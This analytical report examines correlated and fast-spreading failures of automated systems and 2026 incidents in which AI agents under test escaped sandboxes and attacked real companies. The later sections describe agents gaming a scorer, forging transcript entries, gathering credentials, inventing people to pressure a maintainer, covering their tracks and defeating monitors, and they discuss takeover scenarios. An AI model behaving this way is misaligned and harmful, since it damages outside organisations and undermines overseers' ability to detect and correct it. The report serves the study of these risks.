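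This harm is far from catastrophic. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) compared the share of people whom every system fails with the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants, independent errors would shut 1 per cent out of both jobs. If 5 per cent are actually shut out of both, the ratio is 5. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) raised it only sometimes, depending on how developers adapted the model.

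### Do different models make different mistakes?

Language models from separate companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent at random.

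Models from the same company agreed more. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may favor some wrong answers because those answers are closer to the truth. That would explain some of the agreement, but a mistake that every good model makes is still a shared flaw.

Research has found similar patterns in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found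 that two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three rival companies. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the squared error by only about 15 per cent if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, but by more than half if the correlation is 0.2. The size of the gap between the models and humans is uncertain, however, because the human figures come from earlier research and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

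Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models picked for diversity with groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but on at least half of them the gain was less than one answer in a hundred.

All these studies measure wrong answers or similar decisions, so applying their results to harmful acts by agents requires a further inference. Hägele and colleagues' finding about long tasks also counts against the simplest version of the worry. If one model's errors on a long task vary from run to run, a million copies may fail in many different ways at different times. This is somewhat reassuring about accidents, but less so about a flaw that training has put into every copy.

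Researchers also disagree about whether monoculture is bad for the people affected. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants. About 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere if the firms chose at random, but the figure was about 20 per cent when the firms used language models. Yet in a fuller simulation that included job offers, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, and warn against condemning it by a quick analogy with farming. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so he takes the problem seriously.

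### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ran its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

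OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so their approval was a poor proxy for helpfulness. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Their approval was weak reassurance, since the new signal rewarded pleasing users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, and it released the update. It later said this was the wrong decision.

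ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many of them the update affected or harmed. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and that paying users were due to follow on Tuesday 29 April. The episode lasted about five days.

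### Robodebt

Even simple software can cause correlated failure. From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a scheme to recover welfare payments that it thought people should not have received. According to the legal magazine LSJ, an automated process averaged each person's annual income from the tax office over the year and looked for discrepancies with the income on record at the welfare department. The government then demanded money, and recipients had to prove that they didn't owe it.

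A person might earn A$26,000 in six months, lose the job, and claim benefits for the rest of the year while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The rule is accurate for people with a steady wage all year, but many people claim benefits because they don't have one. Human caseworkers would have made mistakes too, but probably not the same mistake about everyone with an irregular income.

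*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, puts the illegitimate debts from Australia's Robodebt scheme at A$1.73 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. In 2023, an official inquiry found that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

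The public was heavily criticising the Robodebt scheme by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. Tribunals had repeatedly rejected this method in individual cases. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement and cancelled all debts based on averaging.

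Robodebt is an imperfect example of misalignment because the software applied the rule that officials had chosen. The rule used averaged income, which was a poor proxy for what people had earned while on benefits, but the harm lasted for years because officials kept the rule after others had told them what was wrong with it.

### One repair for every copy

Uniformity also helps, because one repair can fix every copy. OpenAI's change to the system prompt on Sunday night worked across ChatGPT, whereas nobody could retrain every careless driver overnight. A widely used model also has more users to report its faults. If a million agents ran on a thousand unrelated models, engineers might have a thousand sets of flaws to find.

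But somebody has to notice a flaw before it can be fixed, and flattery is hard to notice when the people receiving it enjoy it. The owner must also control the copies. A company can replace a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded to theirs. Finally, the owner has to want to fix the flaw. The Australian government could have dropped income averaging at any time, but took almost three years to do so after the public outcry. It had less reason to hurry than OpenAI, because people on benefits couldn't switch to another provider as ChatGPT's users could.

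A mistake can reach every copy of a model through the same update system that delivers repairs. For example, an update meant to improve GPT-4o made it flatter users.

Even a perfect repair can come too late. If all million agents in the earlier example meet their trigger on the same day, a repair the next morning prevents none of the harmful acts. If they meet it at random times over a month, a repair on the first evening prevents about 97 per cent of them. This is a good reason to release updates gradually, and OpenAI said after the episode that it would let volunteers try some updates before launch. But gradual release doesn't help if the trigger is something outside the system that reaches every agent at once, such as a particular date or news of a market crash.

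## What does speed add to the danger?

When a system acts fast or its effects spread fast, people have less time to stop a failure that has begun. Rapid improvement in AI also gives them less time to find a flaw in one system before developers build a more capable one on top of it.

### Speed of action

If a system does harm at a steady rate, the total is easy to work out:

harm before the stop = rate of harm × correction time

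A machine that does $1,000 of damage a minute does $10,000 of damage if its owner needs ten minutes to stop it. A machine a hundred times as fast does the same damage in six seconds, before its owner can stop it.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, describes the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one, which still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so the first orders with that setting activated it on the missed server. The old code was supposed to stop trading once it had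 filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that triggered this stop in 2005 and had not tested the old code since. The software made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

The loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million, and stopping after five seconds to less than $1 million.

Knight's staff had chances to act sooner. Its computers began sending e-mails about the error at 8.01 and sent 97 before the market opened at 9.30, but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position growing in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account also held trades from other sources. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Engineers then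 removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers began running the old code too, so the attempted fix made the harm accumulate faster.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the trading when it went over. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion, or some $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit might have ended the trouble almost at once, even without faster staff. The SEC also noted that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the episode. In the SEC's words, speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", though it didn't cause Knight's mistake.

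The software was not misaligned and did nothing to stop the engineers from switching it off. An AI agent that hid what it was doing would take longer to correct, and the harm it did per minute would be multiplied by that longer time.

### Speed of spread

Harm that spreads can accelerate. For example, if a harm affected 100 people at first and the number doubled every day, it would affect 6,400 people after six days but only 800 after three. Responding in three days instead of six would therefore prevent seven-eighths of the harm, compared with half if the harm grew at a steady rate.

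This harm could not keep doubling at the same rate, because the number of victims would exceed the world's population within 27 days. But it could still do most of its damage before anyone reacts.

Software that copies itself from computer to computer can spread in this way. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked other companies' systems. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, then wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he worries a similar but more capable group of agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and he gives no rate of spread. If he is right, an extra day of correction time would matter far more than it did in Knight's case.

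### The flash crash and the circuit breaker

On 6 May 2010, US markets plunged and rebounded very quickly. Regulators traced the trigger to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts as a hedge, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. The trader left the sale to an algorithm, which sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

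Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the rule was to sell 900 in the next. If a panic pushed the volume to 50,000, the rule was to sell 4,500, even if hardly any of the buyers wanted to keep the contracts. The algorithm therefore sold faster as trading grew more frantic.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US futures regulator, said in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* that he thought no single factor had caused the crash. He called for more standardised "deep breath mechanisms" to halt trading briefly when prices moved too violently. Regulators later adopted new circuit breakers, which stop trading automatically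 when a price moves too far.

A circuit breaker can stop the harm while people find out what has gone wrong. But it needs something to measure, and a price is unusually convenient because it is public and changes immediately. Nobody had a comparable gauge for the flattery in GPT-4o. The breaker also has to be protected from tampering by the system it restrains, which is easier with a selling algorithm than with an agent that can break into computers.

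Firms must also install the safeguards. Six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. Knight had to comply from July 2011. Its compliance staff concluded that it did, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

### Harm that nobody can undo

When the harm is a loss of money, even a slow repair can recover much of what a faulty system has taken.

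Now suppose that a system running a laboratory has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of releasing a deadly virus. Over three years, the chance of a release is about 10 per cent. The release takes a moment, and switching the system off afterwards wouldn't stop the virus from spreading, though people could still fight the epidemic with vaccines and quarantine. Correcting the system within a minute instead of a day wouldn't reduce the chance of a release. Only precautions taken beforehand would, such as denying the system access to the virus or requiring a person to approve each dangerous step.

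Stopping a system can still be useful after it has done irreversible harm. If it poisons one person a day, stopping it on the tenth day can't save the first ten people, but it saves everyone it would have poisoned later. When a single event does all the damage, stopping the system afterward can't prevent any of it.

Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, as regulators did after the flash crash. That method doesn't work if people don't survive the first serious failure, which is why Wiener warned in 1960 about actions that were irrevocable as well as fast.

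### AI that speeds up AI research

Suppose testers need six months to find a subtle flaw in a model, and a more capable model arrives every twelve months. They find the flaw six months before the next model arrives. If AI progress doubles in speed, they find it just as the next model arrives. If it quadruples, two newer models have appeared by then, and the flawed model may have helped build both.

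AI could also speed up the testers. If it doubled the pace of both kinds of work, testers would need three months and have six. But AI does little to speed up legislatures, and people who use AI to check AI have to trust the checker. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that researchers who used an OpenAI model to help investigate the July 2026 attack couldn't rule out that the model had misled them, though they didn't notice it doing so.

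In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This shows that Anthropic uses AI heavily, but not that its research is progressing faster, since a company can write a lot of code without having better ideas.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a more direct look at progress by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over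 the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. It is reasonable to conclude that AI was speeding up research at one leading company, but how much is quite uncertain.

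*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much researchers' output would have to rise for AI progress to double in speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used in training and the quality of the methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving them takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these count equally, researchers' output must rise by the square of the speedup in methods, or about four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is roughly ten times, after allowing for the easiest ideas being found first. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

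Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak support. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier staff survey at Anthropic and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find such speed-ups hard to judge.

The extrapolation could also fail if part of the work stays slow. Readers raised this objection to a related estimate by Thomas Kwa, also of METR. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, then even instantaneous coding would only double their output. One reader wrote that faster coding had let a team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones about as often as before.

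Anthropic may already have missed a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published almost four months after 15 July, agrees that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe, but argues that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Attempts to buy time

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement about the automation of AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI's capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they didn't call for an immediate one. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI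 and Meta AI.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety and security work fell short. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry.

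The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. It found that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Eli Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The gain is small because Anthropic would continue its other research while pretraining waits. The 14-day wait would do more if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

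Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk.

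These are highly uncertain forecasts about systems that don't exist yet. They also estimate only how long dangerous capabilities would be postponed, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. Amodei said the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The number alone doesn't show how serious the issues were, but a company can use six weeks well even if dangerous AI arrives only three days later. In the earlier example, the company can give the testers more of the available time.

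Whether to slow AI development or stop it is a separate dispute. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a halt is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The comparison assumes that the edge is close, which neither side can establish.

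### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that faster AI research will soon transform the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that even if researchers invent AI methods quickly, companies still have to turn those methods into products, and organisations have to change how they work to use them. Electric generators were common for almost 40 years before they did much for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

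Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example from AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't learn through millions of crashes.

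They also expect people to remain in control. They argue that few tasks require superhuman speed, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people supervise the whole system. Organisations can limit a system's access, monitor what it does and make its actions reversible. If a robot stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly, people would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

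They therefore consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They prefer *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from surprises, to drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few organisations. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, such restrictions would concentrate power and make society more fragile. But they concede that making powerful AI widely available would be dangerous if uncontrollable superintelligence were possible.

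METR's findings don't refute this case. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly accept that research methods could improve at any speed, and the measured acceleration is mostly on tasks with clear answers, which they consider a poor guide to practical usefulness. Li and Bye's projections don't refute it either, because they don't show how much work people will hand over to agents. The 2024 usage figures are also weak evidence about the end of 2026, because they predate most of the growth in agents.

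AI companies, however, adopt their own products quickly. Anthropic didn't have to rebuild its facilities before Claude could write most of its code. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the risks to come mainly from deployment, not development, but in July 2026 the OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, and slow adoption elsewhere did not protect them.

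The record on human control is mixed. Knight's order software was a narrow automatic tool in a regulated industry, and the people supervising it still lost control for 45 minutes. Yet the market showed the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, and Knight bore the $460 million loss.

The essay cites the flash crash as a model for regulation because new curbs on trading followed it. Regulating after the first failure is acceptable when that failure costs money and prices recover the same afternoon. But the essay leaves out military AI, where a first failure could do far more harm. The authors also acknowledge that regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. In 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in high-stakes work, and they named the adoption rate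 as a key measure to watch.

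## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, though nobody had told them to. By late September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute had all disclosed smaller incidents in which agents under test acted against real people or companies. Investigators could read much of what the agents wrote as they worked, so the incidents are a partial test of the argument about misalignment.

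### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model can do before deciding what safeguards the model needs, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public.

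Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Agents left their test environment and reached the internet, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log.

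In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. Some agents had held the right flag for days, and the attack did nothing for their scores.

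This was an odd kind of reward hacking. The score was a proxy for hacking skill, and the agents were pursuing their own mistaken idea of that score.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks altogether. OpenAI found that they gathered access, credentials and information that might help the group, which looks like a mild form of power-seeking. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own task to run experiments for the others.

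Some agents joined the attack even after recognising that it lay outside their task. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused, but went ahead after another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and some took destructive action of their own to stop the transfer of private data.

Correlated failure was therefore only part of the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never took part. Shared training made many agents willing to join, and the messages let hundreds of them use what one agent had discovered.

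The agents also tried to hide their cheating. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, all of them small. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and, according to Greenblatt, seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts don't quite match, which matters because people rely on such records to find out what an agent did.

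The outside investigation also had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

### What training had to do with it

OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to rewards given in training. When tools were missing or broken, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings, and some earned rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got past the restriction, copied the original and received a high reward.

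To test this explanation, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real training exercises that models could cheat on (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much in the hacking simulations.

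Flawed rewards made a capable language model willing to do serious harm, although only in simulation, and for a score rather than for control over people. This is relevant to Thorstad's objection that the known failures of training are mild and come from very simple systems. Flawed rewards are also common. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training exercises to check them, and flagged more than 10 per cent for problems such as cheating or broken tasks.

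### Three weeks from alert to response

OpenAI had chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through an improvised message board and other cases of agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call decided the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI revoked their credentials and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

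They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They went from a first foothold to administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert and eight days after the break-in began, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

People spent much of the correction time working out what the signs meant, as they did at Knight Capital. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It wants to make such shutdowns fully automatic, similar to a stock market's circuit breaker.

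OpenAI didn't end the attack on Hugging Face. Activity wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. It removed the attackers' access and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were.

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack log in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. It then used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. So while AI can make it harder to correct harm in time, it can also speed up the correction if responders have a model they can use.

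The attack did real but limited damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and data, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

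### Incidents at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.

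Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as severe. Nobody noticed the January incident for seven months. Of the three organisations in the July report, the two that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything either.

On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. A letter from the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular had also built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, so the two competing developers' precautions were less independent than they might have seemed.

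Google had three similar cases. Each time, its model stopped after finding that it had entered a real company's systems. Google had known about the cases since July but considered them too minor to announce. It disclosed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes. Other developers may have made the same judgement, so there have probably been more cases than those made public.

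The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

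In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

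### Mistake or misalignment?

If Claude sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it made a mistake, and better information would have prevented the harm. Anthropic leaned towards this explanation in July. It called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and took some comfort that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

By September Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. When they showed fresh copies of the model the computer output from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also restarted the original run from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm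 but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The newest model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually kept attacking when the researchers reran its incident. The behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, looks more like a mistake. It knew its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

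Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make the same error. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

The September assessment did not find all the kinds of behavior that investigators found at OpenAI. Each Claude model worked alone, kept to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it did.

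### Measurements since the summer

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of trials, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

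Anthropic also measured biased reasoning directly. It had generally declined from one released model to the next, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed the least on a new test. Anthropic found no single cause of biased reasoning, but adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on the same test, which may explain part of the improvement.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. None had combined a hacking task with no permitted solution and conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. Anthropic has since added such a test, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

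Even a rate much lower than 30 per cent could be a problem when many agents are running. If 50 agents each had an independent 3 per cent chance of breaking out of a test environment, the chance that at least one would break out would be about 78 per cent. Lowering the rate for each agent helps less if one agent's success can spread to the rest, as it did in July, when hundreds of agents used what a few had discovered.

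### How alarming were the incidents?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, took the July attack as a major warning. Cotra wrote that it felt more than halfway from the reward hacks known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, a single agent typically edited a test or read an answer file. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to defeat the scorer and hide what they had done.

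Cotra fears that after another jump of this size, agents might set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then disable the systems meant to detect it and bring in newer models until they controlled the company's research. Cotra expects agents to be capable of setting up such an operation within about six months.

"Halfway" is a judgement, since nobody can measure how close the agents came, and the second half may be much harder. To take over a company, agents would have to keep pursuing an aim long after one test ended and hide from people looking for them. The July agents hid poorly from people, but they put most of their effort into fooling a scorer, so their behaviour doesn't show how well they could have hidden.

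Some people at Anthropic went further in September. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead there, said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

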